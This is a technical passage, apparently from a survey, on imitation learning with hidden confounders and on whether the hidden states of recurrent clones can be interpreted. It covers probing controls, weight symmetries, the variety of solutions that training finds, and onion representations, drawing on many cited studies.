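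Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, call this kind of problem causal delusion and cite Ortega and colleagues' 2021 work on it. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, call it the "latching effect", a name from a 2022 paper by Swamy and colleagues. In the lanes, the deluded clone already has the lowest possible log loss, so more demonstrations of the same kind cannot correct it. This differs from copying at the traffic light, where a clone with a lower log loss would have been a better driver.

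Asking the expert what it would do in the clone's own runs can correct this mistake. In runs where the clone is in the left lane after two left and three right flashes, the expert chooses to turn right 80% of the time. Training on those answers, as DAgger does, teaches the clone that its lane gives no information about which way to turn beyond what the flashes give.

### When imitating a privileged expert works

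Robotics researchers often use privileged experts deliberately. They train an expert in a simulator that reveals the full state, which is comparatively easy, and then train a clone that sees only what the real robot will see. Song and colleagues studied when this works better than using reinforcement learning to train a policy directly on the robot's observations.

Their analysis measures how uncertain the expert's action is given the clone's history. At each step, this uncertainty is one minus the probability of the expert's most likely action given the history, averaged over histories. In the basic corridor, it is zero while the expert walks forward and 0.104 at the junction. A clone that uses the correct belief and samples its actions loses at most twice the sum of these values, or 0.208. The actual loss is 0.17.

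Whether more observations reduce the uncertainty depends on whether the state keeps changing at random. The prize in the corridor never moves, so more flashes would help, and the majority of eleven would be wrong only 1.2% of the time. If the prize moved to a random side before each flash, only the last flash would be informative, and the error would stay at 20% for any number of flashes. Song and colleagues prove a general version for environments in which each observation identifies the state except with a small probability $\delta$. If the state changes deterministically, the loss from imitating the expert with a correct belief stays on the order of $\delta$ for runs of any length, but if it changes at random, the mismatch with the expert can grow in proportion to $\delta H$.

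Song and colleagues' experiments on three simulated walking and running tasks are consistent with this. Without random disturbances, DAgger with a privileged expert performed best and was faster than reinforcement learning. Plain behaviour cloning was competitive on the easiest task but fell behind on the other two. It also got worse with longer horizons, which Foster and colleagues had not found on similar tasks where the clone could represent the expert. At higher levels of added motor noise, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger.

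The best expert to imitate was sometimes one trained for different conditions. For a humanoid figure with moderate motor noise, experts trained with more noise produced better clones. Song and colleagues attribute this to those experts' smoother behaviour, since a clone that confuses two similar states makes a smaller mistake if the expert acts similarly in both.

*Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise shows that imitating a privileged expert can fail to produce a near-optimal policy, even when the observations are quite informative. The paper also identifies a condition under which this imitation is provably efficient. The condition covers environments where the last few observations and actions determine the state.

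### Using the distant past as an instrument

Some confounding is unknown even to the expert. Shao and colleagues give the example of an airline whose experts set profit margins. They know about seasonal demand that the dataset leaves out. The recorded prices also include operating costs, which the experts did not know when they set the margin. If $\kappa_t$ is what only the expert knows and $\xi_t$ is the noise from costs, the recorded action is

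$$a_t = \pi^*(s_t, \kappa_t) + \xi_t.$$

The costs also affect the recorded states, so the recent history carries information about $\xi_t$. A clone trained on these prices learns to reproduce the effect of costs as if it were part of the experts' judgement.

The method assumes that noise $k$ or more steps apart is independent. The history up to step $t-k$ then contains no information about the current noise, but it still helps to predict the current situation. Economists call such a variable an *instrument*. Shao and colleagues look for a policy $\hat\pi$ whose errors average to zero given the earlier history:

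$$\mathbb{E}\left[a_t - \hat\pi(\eta_t) \mid \eta_{t-k}\right] = 0.$$

To find one, they first train a model that generates continuations of the earlier history, and then fit the policy to those continuations.

In a simulation of ticket pricing, ordinary clones did little better than random policies, with or without a history. The new method came closest to the expert, but its advantage shrank as $k$ grew, because events from 20 steps ago are weak evidence about the present. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action and that the user knows $k$ or an upper limit for it. Shao and colleagues say that these assumptions often fail in healthcare, so the method may not suit the Alzheimer's clinic's scan records.

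Even with the noise removed, the clone still lacks the expert's private knowledge, because the method is designed to learn the average of the expert's actions given the history. If left counts as +1 and right as −1, the privileged corridor expert's average after two left flashes and one right is 0.6, which is equivalent to a 0.8 probability of going left.

### Shortcuts that look like memories

In the two-lane example, the original expert sees only three flashes and picks the lane on the majority side, so the lane and the majority agree in every demonstration. A clone can therefore predict every final turn from its current lane, without remembering any flashes. A probe trained on the expert's runs to read "most flashes pointed left" from this clone's hidden state would be perfectly accurate if the state contained the lane.

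If someone pushed the walker into the other lane, the probe's output would change even though the flashes had not. More expert runs could not reveal the error, because the lane matches the majority of flashes in all of them. Testing a probe on held-out demonstrations has the same weakness, and in Mark and colleagues' password task it would have missed the failure on rollouts. An interpreter needs runs in which the variables the hidden state might encode no longer match, such as the clone's own rollouts or runs with deliberate disturbances.

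Such a hidden state may still be easy to interpret. "The walker is in the left lane" is a simple and correct description of this one. But on the expert's data, a different label fits the state equally well, and a person who knows the task would try that label first.

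## What it would take for a hidden state to explain an action

The walker's lane is easy to read from a hidden state, which fits badly with Hüyük and colleagues' view that such states are unreadable in general. They call a clone arguably transparent when the state of the world is visible, because it maps states to actions. Using a recurrent network to cope with partial observability, they write, "immediately gives up on ease of interpretability", because the network's hidden states are a black box. They want a description that identifies the factors behind each decision in language a doctor readily understands.

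They assumed the black-box claim rather than demonstrating it. They did train a recurrent clone for comparison, and it predicted the decisions in the Alzheimer's records about as well as their own model did. But the clone has no score in their test of how accurately each method recovers a simulated doctor's beliefs, because nobody has labelled any part of its hidden state as a belief.

### The argument in premises

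A fuller argument for the claim would go like this:

1. Training constrains only the clone's actions.
2. Many internal codes produce the same actions.
3. A code need not align with single units, or with single directions (weighted sums of units).
4. An explanation needs states with known meanings.
5. Therefore, nobody can read the hidden states of a recurrent clone as explanations.

Premise 1 is true of the training loss, which depends on the hidden state only through the action probabilities. But a perfect clone must still have different hidden states for histories that require different behaviour later, so the state isn't arbitrary. Premise 2 has experimental support. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks with different activation functions solve the same tasks with different circuits and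 behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

For premise 3, take a corridor clone with two hidden units. Let $d$ be the number of left flashes minus the number of right flashes, and $k$ the number of steps since the last flash. One unit holds $d + k$ and the other holds $d - k$. A value of 3 in the first unit could mean that $d$ is 3 and the last flash has just occurred, or that $d$ is 1 and the last flash was two steps ago, so neither unit has a plain meaning by itself. But someone who ran this clone through all eight flash sequences and recorded both units at every step would soon notice that half their sum is $d$.

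The argument fails here. Premises 1 to 3 show that nobody fixed the state's meaning in advance, while premise 4 requires a meaning that someone knows. The conclusion follows only if a meaning that nobody assigned cannot be discovered, but researchers have discovered such meanings. UC San Diego's *How do we reach decisions* describes tiny networks, fitted to the choices of animals and humans, that were small enough to understand and revealed strategies scientists had overlooked for decades. The premises support only the weaker conclusion that interpreting a recurrent clone takes investigation, which may fail.

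### Four requirements

Suppose the investigator concludes that a clone turned left because its hidden state recorded a majority of left flashes. This explains the turn only if four things hold:

- **Decoding:** one can recover the majority side from the state.
- **Use:** the policy uses that information to choose the turn.
- **Prediction:** the account predicts what the clone does in new rollouts, including its mistakes.
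- **Comprehension:** a person who knows the task, but not neural networks, can follow the account.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) draws a similar list from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property in a particular case. The third condition matters because people often want explanations of failures. Suppose a clone sees two left flashes and one right, then turns right. "It misremembered the majority" explains the mistake if the hidden state encoded "right" as the majority on that run and changing it to "left" would have produced a left turn.

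### Control tasks for probes

A probe's high accuracy can be due to the probe itself rather than the state it reads. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check this. Their probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appeared. These labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe has to memorise each word's label. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy on the random ones.

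| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is so good at memorising that its 97.3% says little about how ELMo represents parts of speech.

The single GRU unit described earlier shows the same problem in the corridor. Its final value differs slightly across the eight flash sequences. A control task would label each sequence "left" or "right" at random, which allows 256 possible labellings. A probe that only compares the unit's value with a threshold can reproduce 16 of them, so it is informative that the majority side is one of those 16. If a probe were flexible enough to reproduce all 256, it would find the majority side in any state that differs for each of the eight sequences.

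A probe trained on hidden states from successive steps can also succeed by decoding only the elapsed time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for this in language models by shuffling labels among hidden states from the same position in a chain of reasoning. All 50 of its main probes did better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. For the robot that enters a password, the same control could show whether a probe decodes the number of button presses or only the elapsed time.

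Low selectivity is harder to interpret. The probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% on random labels, although the paper's other tests had suggested that it was selective. The paper questions whether such a score is due to the probe alone. A state that clearly identifies each word makes any labelling of words easier to learn.

### Information that the policy never uses

Suppose the lamp flashes red in some runs and blue in others, with no relation to the prize or to the expert's turn. A clone stores the colour perfectly in one unit, but that unit's weights to the rest of the network are all zero. The simplest possible probe recovers the colour without error and has high selectivity. Changing the unit from red to blue never changes a turn, so the explanation "It turned left because the lamp was red" is false, even though it is easy to follow.

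Trained networks can store information they don't need. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some were trained only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help them. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from the state of one such LSTM 78% of the time, compared with 80% for an LSTM trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random initial vectors, the figures were 63% and 64%. In an artificial task that required comparing only the first letters of two strings, a probe could detect well above chance whether a string contained a randomly inserted *c*. Smaller networks did the task equally well and retained less of this information.

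To test for use, one has to change the state. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, did this with a recurrent network that solves puzzles by repeatedly refining its answer. On Sudoku, their probes detected rule violations from the network's state with about 88% accuracy. They then removed from the state $z$ the direction $w$ that a probe relied on, where $w$ has length one:

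$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot w)\,w.$$

Removing a direction found by a probe had about the same small effect as removing a random direction. Setting one of the network's two states entirely to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19 percentage points. The network clearly depends on its state, but the probes did not locate the part it depends on. These results also don't show that the network does not use information about rule violations, because other directions may carry the same information. Harding's stricter test for use removes everything about the property that the rest of the network could decode and leaves the state otherwise unchanged. Experiments can only approximate this.

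Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied networks that count objects in images. Replacing certain internal vectors changed the count, although probes recovered little about the count from them. Sometimes a network does use the information a probe finds. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) used a probe to decode a belief about an unseen, changing state from a language model, then steered the model's predictions by altering only the part of its activity that the probe had identified.

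Whether a policy uses a piece of information can also depend on how it picks actions. For example, a clone might give "left" a probability of 0.9 after a left majority and 0.6 after a right majority. The flashes then affect how often it turns left if it samples its actions, but have no effect if it always takes the more probable action, which is left in both cases. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that always produces the same answer, even though the correct answer can be worked out exactly from its scores.

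### Accounts that fail on new runs

A quantity can be decodable and in use while the description of it is still wrong. The leaky counter, for example, multiplies its value by 0.9 at each step before adding the new flash. After any three flashes, its sign matches the majority, and reversing the sign reverses the turn. The description "it turns to the side with more flashes" therefore passes every test on ordinary runs. But after four left flashes followed by three right ones, the left flashes contribute 2.51 and the right ones 2.71, so the clone turns right. This error matters if the clone will ever receive seven flashes.

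Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, found a gap of this kind in networks trained on a simulated nerve. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the electrical pulses of a squid's nerve fibre with three unobserved quantities called gates, $n$, $m$ and $h$, which control the currents through the membrane. Each gate $x$ moves towards a level set by the voltage $V$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{x_\infty(V) - x}{\tau_x(V)}.$$

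A gate that reacts quickly has a short time constant $\tau_x$. Zang and colleagues trained their networks on current and voltage, but not on the gates. In the main design, a GRU compressed the last 15 milliseconds into a few numbers, and a learned rule carried these forward to predict the next 20 milliseconds. They fit a decoder from these numbers and the voltage to the three gates only after training.

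They then tested separately whether the network predicted the nerve's response, whether the decoder recovered the gates, whether it still recovered them under new kinds of stimulation, and whether the decoded gates changed as the equations require. The table gives $R^2$ scores (1 is perfect) for the fast gate $m$ when the experimenter sets the voltage.

| Numbers in the network's state | $m$ from voltage alone | $m$ from state and voltage | Rate of change of $m$ |
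|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.976 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

A score above 0.99 is less impressive when the voltage alone gives 0.976, although adding the state removed at least two thirds of the remaining error. The decoded gate still did not move as the equations require, partly because an error of $e$ in a gate's value changes the rate prescribed by the equation by $e/\tau_x$. An error of 0.01 therefore changes the rate fifty times as much with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds as with one of 5. The rest of the discrepancy comes from the network's own dynamics as they appear through the decoder, and the two parts can add or cancel.

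The test could detect the right mechanism. When Zang and colleagues replaced the network's state with two known correct descriptions of the gates, the rate of change scored 0.995 and 0.970. The gap also appeared in other architectures, including the best predictor in the study, which decoded $m$ at 0.993 but scored only 0.41 on its rate of change. These results come from one simulated nerve with fixed parameters, and the networks predicted measurements, not an expert's actions.

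The equivalent test in the corridor would examine how the hidden state updates as well as what value it stores. An experimenter would start from a state that decodes as a lead of one, show the clone a left flash, and check whether the new state decodes as a lead of two. If the probe also receives the latest observation, the experimenter should compare it with a probe that receives only that observation.

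### Accounts that nobody can follow

Anyone with a complete list of a clone's weights and instructions for the arithmetic can calculate its action probabilities in every rollout. But no doctor could work out from that list why a patient waited a year for a scan. For a GRU with 32 hidden units and seven inputs, the hidden-state update alone has 3,840 weights and biases.

An account that a doctor can follow has to leave things out and use terms the doctor already knows. Each omission can make the account somewhat less accurate on new runs. Hüyük and colleagues showed nine clinicians one patient's history, both as a raw record of tests and decisions and as a sequence of estimated beliefs about the disease. All nine preferred the beliefs. A harder test of comprehension would be to have them predict the next decision from what they had seen.

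### The clone's reasons and the doctor's

An account that meets all four requirements explains the clone, but it may not explain why the doctor skipped the scan. That is enough when the clone itself is in use, for example on a robot. An auditor who wants to understand the doctor needs to know whether the clone reaches its decisions the same way the doctor does.

A model can match a person's actions without its hidden state explaining them. Hüyük and colleagues simulated a doctor who tests a patient repeatedly and stops once confident that the patient is healthy, but who wrongly thinks the test seldom misses the disease. Two fitted models both reproduced the doctor's tendency to stop after two negative results. One correctly estimated the doctor's confidence threshold at about 90%. The other relied on an estimate of the test's true reliability and estimated the threshold at about 70%. For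 example, suppose the doctor thinks each negative result triples the odds that the patient is healthy. Two results then raise even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If each result really multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, the same two results justify only about 70% confidence.

Both models consist of beliefs and decision rules that a person can read, so the problem is not unique to recurrent networks. Hüyük and colleagues accept this limit. They say their method describes how someone is effectively behaving, and they don't claim that it identifies the person's real intentions.

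Psychologists are having a similar dispute about Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, which introduced Centaur, reports that it was trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 experiments and predicts new participants' choices better than existing cognitive models. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, reply that it models behaviour without cognition because it specifies no mechanism. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in people's successive choices, and reports that it beats the cognitive models even without a description of the task. Fully interpreting Centaur might therefore reveal much about how choices follow one another but little about how people solve the tasks.

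A policy's fit to recorded actions is not enough to show how the expert chose them. Radmard, Bays and Lengyel (2025), in *Setting up for failure*, trained recurrent networks to reproduce errors characteristic of humans and animals in a cognitive task. The networks' internal dynamics correctly predicted qualitative features of recordings from macaque brains.

A hospital has no such recordings, but it can present the doctor with cases where the candidate accounts predict different actions. Suppose the doctor switches to a new test and knows that each negative result doubles the odds that the patient is healthy. Starting from even odds, a doctor with a 70% threshold would stop testing after two negative results, and one with a 90% threshold would stop after four.

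## Why one behaviour fits many internal codes

Many internal codes can produce the same actions. A few lines of algebra prove this for the simplest recurrent policies and show which properties of a hidden state depend on the code.

### A change of basis

Take a policy with a linear update and a linear readout:

$$h_t = V h_{t-1} + U x_t, \qquad s_t = w^\top h_t.$$

The score $s_t$ is the log-odds of turning left, and the state starts at zero. Now choose any invertible matrix $M$ and build a second policy with the weights

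$$V' = M V M^{-1}, \qquad U' = M U, \qquad w'^\top = w^\top M^{-1}.$$

If the second policy's previous state is $M h_{t-1}$, its next state is

$$V' M h_{t-1} + U' x_t = M V h_{t-1} + M U x_t = M h_t,$$

and its score is $w^\top M^{-1} M h_t = s_t$. Both policies start at zero, so this holds at every step. The two hidden states differ throughout the run, but the action probabilities are identical on every possible input. This is a *change of basis*.

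For a small example, let the first unit of a corridor policy count left flashes minus right flashes. The second unit also adds each flash, but it halves its value at every step, and the readout ignores it:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

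The new weights are then

$$V' = \begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \quad U' = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad w' = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 \\ 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

| After | Original state | New state | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 5 |
| left, right | (0, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 |
| left, right, left | (1, 0.75) | (1.75, 0.25) | 5 |

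In the original policy, one unit equals the count and the other is irrelevant, while in the new policy neither unit equals the count and both have the same readout weight. Setting the second unit to zero at the junction after ten blank steps leaves the original policy's score unchanged but halves the new policy's score.

Some properties are the same in both policies. The count is still half the sum of the two new units, so a linear probe can recover it equally well from either state. $V$ and $V'$ also have the same eigenvalues, 1 and 0.5, which are the factors by which the two memories are multiplied at each step. Both policies therefore have a permanent memory and a fading one, even though no single unit in the new policy corresponds to either.

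### Exact symmetries of tanh and gated networks

With the update $h_t = \tanh(V h_{t-1} + U x_t)$, the same substitution works only if $\tanh(Mz) = M\tanh(z)$ for every vector $z$. Doubling a unit fails, because $\tanh(2) = 0.96$ while $2\tanh(1) = 1.52$. Reordering the units works, and so does reversing the sign of a unit, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$.

Albertini and Sontag proved in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks* that almost all networks of this kind have no other exact symmetries. If two of them start from zero and give the same outputs on every input sequence, they have the same number of units and their weights differ only by reordering and sign changes. A network with $n$ units has $2^n\, n!$ such versions, or about $10^{45}$ for 32 units. These versions don't make the network harder to interpret, because understanding one is enough to understand the rest.

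The theorem covers networks without biases or gates, and it excludes special cases such as two units with the same input weights. Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, extended it to other starting states, provided that the network is *observable*, meaning that for any two different starting states, some input sequence leads to different outputs. A clone that stores the lamp's colour in a unit that nothing reads is not observable, and its behaviour gives no evidence of how it encodes the colour.

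Reordering a GRU's units also leaves its behaviour unchanged, as does reversing the signs of both a unit's candidate value and every weight applied to that unit's value. Mixing units generally changes the behaviour, because each gate multiplies one unit's value separately. Albertini and Sontag's proof does not extend to gates, so it does not rule out other symmetries in GRUs.

This does not make a clone's learned code unique. The theorem applies to networks whose outputs are exactly equal on all inputs, whereas cloning only brings the outputs close to the expert's actions on the recorded inputs. If one clone gives the correct turn a probability of 0.993 and another gives it 0.991, they are different functions, so the theorem does not imply that their codes are related.

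Dräger (2026), in *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, shows how much a network can change without affecting its task. A tanh network with 72 units read eight patterns and then replayed them repeatedly without further input. Removing one group of couplings between directions in its state left replay accuracy at 100%, but removing another group reduced it to about 64% (chance is 50%). A second network, trained under a constraint on its weights, replayed the patterns perfectly with almost none of these couplings. Dräger cautions that the first network may use only a few directions of its state, so the harmless removal may have missed them.

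### Several codes for the corridor

A corridor clone could store the evidence from the flashes in any of these forms:

| Flashes | Count | Log-odds | Probability | Two counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 left | 3 | 4.16 | 0.985 | 3 and 0 |
| 2 left, 1 right | 1 | 1.39 | 0.8 | 2 and 1 |
| 1 left, 2 right | −1 | −1.39 | 0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| 3 right | −3 | −4.16 | 0.015 | 0 and 3 |

The two counters tally left and right flashes separately. With a suitable readout, all four codes give the same turn every time.

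The count and the log-odds differ only in scale, so "it stores the count" and "it stores the belief" are both correct descriptions of the same numbers. The two descriptions would differ only if the lamp's reliability varied, because a clone that tracked the belief would then give more weight to the more reliable flashes. If the clone stored the probability instead, a linear probe would misread the count, because the probability is a curved function of it. The best linear probe would read 2.6 when the count is 3 and 1.6 when it is 1.

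Clones can also agree on every demonstration and differ elsewhere. For example, one clone might keep the exact count while another stores the probability, rounded to two decimals after each flash. They make the same turn after all eight sequences of three flashes. In a longer run, five left flashes raise the rounded probability to 0.80, 0.94, 0.98, 0.99 and then 1.00, after which Bayes' rule cannot lower it. If six right flashes follow, the first clone turns right and the second still turns left.

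There are 32 possible sequences of five flashes, and $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, ways to assign a turn to each. Demonstrations with three flashes do not rule out any of these assignments. A clone's response to five flashes depends on its architecture and on how training adjusted its weights.

### Different solutions from the same training

Most evidence on how much trained networks vary comes from neuroscience, where researchers use recurrent networks as models of brain circuits. They usually train these networks on the correct outputs, which is similar to cloning an expert that never makes a mistake.

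In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) began with a network of two units and four weights. Its state started at (1, 0) and had to be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained 10,000 copies from random starting weights. Some settled near the target, some kept circling past it, and others passed through it and decayed to zero. The loss depended only on the state at time 10, so all of these were good solutions.

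They then trained 400 networks with 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks. In one, the network received two pulses of different strengths and had to report which was stronger. During the delay between pulses, some networks stored the first strength in an almost constant state and others in an oscillation. In another task, the network received two pulses and had to respond after a wait equal to the interval between them. One network's states followed the same path during the interval and the wait, and this path led to a response even without the second pulse. When the second pulse came later than in training, the network therefore responded before it arrived. Other networks that performed equally well in training did not make this mistake.

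Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied what increases or reduces *solution degeneracy*, their term for the variation among networks that do the same task equally well. They trained 3,400 networks on four tasks: remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses across a delay, generating a sine wave, and tracking a position from movements. Each condition had 50 networks with different starting weights, all trained to about the same error.

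They measured the variation in three ways. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied. For weights, they compared each pair of recurrent weight matrices after the best possible reordering of units. For dynamics, they fitted a matrix $A$ to each network's activity that predicts the next step from the present one, and compared the matrices after the best rotation or reflection $C$:

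$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C} \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert.$$

This allows for some changes of basis, so two networks can count as similar even if their individual units have nothing in common. The weight measure allows for reordering but not for sign changes, so two tanh networks that compute the same function can still count as different.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
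|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

"Feature learning" means that training reshapes the network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. When feature learning was stronger, the networks' dynamics on the training task became more alike, but their behaviour on longer trials became less alike. Similar dynamics on the demonstrations therefore don't guarantee similar behaviour on new runs. Huang and colleagues found the effect of size while holding the strength of feature learning constant as they widened the networks. They note that widening a network otherwise often weakens feature learning, which can make the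 dynamics less alike.

A harder task can reduce the variation because fewer solutions meet its demands. In the pulse comparison, the dynamics became more alike when the delay was longer, or when the network had to output the size of the difference as well as its sign. This suggests that richer demonstrations may narrow the range of codes an interpreter has to consider for a clone.

Networks trained on the same task can differ more in some parts of their solution than in others. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch their average output among four rhythms on command. In every network, the units that produced the slowest rhythm were largely separate from those that produced the other three. The networks differed in how the three faster rhythms shared units and in the mechanism for switching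 between a given pair of rhythms. An account of the faster rhythms based on one network might therefore have been wrong for another, although its account of the slowest rhythm would have held for all 20.

### Memories that keep moving

Standard training may find only a small part of what is possible. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed a method to force it to look elsewhere:

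1. Train a reference network on the task.
2. Train a second network on the same task, with a penalty if a linear formula can predict the reference network's activity from its own. The penalty ignores the activity that directly determines the output, which has to be similar.
3. Train a third network with penalties for both earlier ones, and so on.

The comparison group for each task was 40 standard networks, with ten random starts at each of four scales of initial weights. In one task, a cue told the network which of two noisy signals to add up. All 40 standard networks stored the running total along lines of *fixed points*, which are states that hardly change when no new signal arrives. The penalised networks used oscillations instead of fixed points, and a linear formula recovered the irrelevant signal less reliably from their activity than from that of the standard networks.

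Penalised networks could also store three on-off values without using fixed points. Across the tasks, the alternative solutions tended to keep information in directions that changed over time, and they outperformed the standard ones in some difficult or unfamiliar conditions. Many codes are therefore possible, but ordinary training strongly favours a simple family of them, at least on tasks like these, so interpretation is easier than the number of possible codes would suggest.

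A moving memory in the corridor could be a chain of units in which each unit copies the value of the one before it at every step. The flashes enter at one end and reach the other when the walker gets to the junction, and the readout then adds them up. This policy makes the same turns as the counter, but a probe trained on the units that hold the flashes at step 5 would read only blanks from them at step 10. No change of basis turns one policy into the other, because the counter has an eigenvalue of 1 and the chain's eigenvalues are all zero. If the chain is just long enough for the training corridor, one extra blank step pushes the first flash off the end.

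Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analyse when each kind of memory is preferable. Their linear network receives a number and must output it after a delay of $\tau$. For an input direction $b$, a readout direction $c$ and recurrent weights $W$, this requires only that

$$c^\top e^{(W-I)\tau}\, b = 1,$$

which many combinations of weights satisfy. If the network should have small weights, the best solution is a single pattern of activity that persists through the delay. If it should have little activity, a long chain is much better. The number passes through many directions and grows until it reaches the readout at the right moment. With $N$ units, the total squared activity for an input of typical size cannot be less than $\tau/N$, and a chain can come within a factor of about $\pi$ of this limit. The disadvantage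 is that chains with very low activity also amplify noise.

Gradient descent from small initial weights leads to a solution close to the persistent pattern. In the low-activity networks, the directions with the largest activity during the delay are not the ones along which a small change most affects the output. Researchers who start by examining the largest patterns of activity, as is common, could therefore miss the ones that control the action.

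### Onion codes

In most cases so far, a direction or combination of units has isolated each remembered item at a given moment. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found GRUs in which no direction or combination of units does this. These networks read up to nine symbols from a set of 30 and then repeated them in order.

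The code of the smallest networks resembles the digits of a decimal number. A single unit could store 7, 3 and 9 as 7.39. The first digit is the easiest to read because it is the largest part of the number. Subtracting the 7 leaves 0.39, where the 3 is the largest part. This state has only one direction, so no direction can isolate the second digit, but adding 0.2 still changes the 3 to a 5.

In the GRUs, each symbol has a direction and each position has a scale, and the hidden state is approximately the sum of the scaled symbols. When the network outputs a symbol, it also receives it as the next input, which lets it remove that symbol's contribution and expose the next one. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion representations". To replace the symbol at position $j$, they learned a vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale $s_j$ for each position, and changed the state to

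$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}).$$

They compared this intervention with two that assume linear codes, one with a separate set of directions for each position and the other with a separate set for each pair of neighbouring symbols. An intervention succeeded if the network then repeated the whole sequence with the intended changes.

| Hidden units | Task accuracy | One set of directions per position | One set per neighbouring pair | Onion |
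|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95% | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 97% | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 100% | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 100% | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 100% | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A 64-unit network probably uses an onion code because it lacks room to give every combination of symbol and position its own independent direction. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, but an onion code needs only 30 directions, one per symbol, because it distinguishes positions by scale. The behaviour of the update gates is consistent with this explanation. In a 64-unit network, they all closed gradually together as the sequence went on, so later symbols entered at smaller scales. In a 1,024-unit network, different gates closed sharply at different positions, which stored each symbol in its own units.

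On the 64-unit networks, linear probes and small neural network probes failed to read the whole sequence at once. A probe designed to remove one symbol after another recovered the sequence with about 98% accuracy. A probe can therefore fail because the investigator assumed the wrong kind of code, even if the hidden state contains all the information.

The onion intervention also works on the largest networks, although these have a separate set of directions for each position. Its success does not show that these networks rely on an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the intervention works because it can imitate the effect of the networks' gates closely enough.

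These results come from one simple task, and an onion code suits sequences that the network has to recall in a fixed order. Qian and Pehlevan's 2025 experiments later produced other nonlinear codes in penalised networks, which encoded task variables less linearly than standard ones. But the penalty pushed those networks away from the usual solution, whereas the small GRUs learned onion codes through ordinary training.

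### The case for universality

Interpreting one trained network teaches us more about others if they share a mechanism. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) provide the best evidence that separately trained networks can share one. They trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, covering every combination of four architectures (including GRUs and LSTMs), two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation, with 30 random seeds for each combination.

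The first comparison was of the hidden states' geometry, using linear transformations that made two networks' activity match as well as possible. This method largely discounts differences in the choice of axes, but the networks still clustered by architecture and activation function, so their codes differed in other ways too. Geometry was also a poor guide to function. In one task, trained networks with different activation functions could resemble each other less than they resembled untrained networks.

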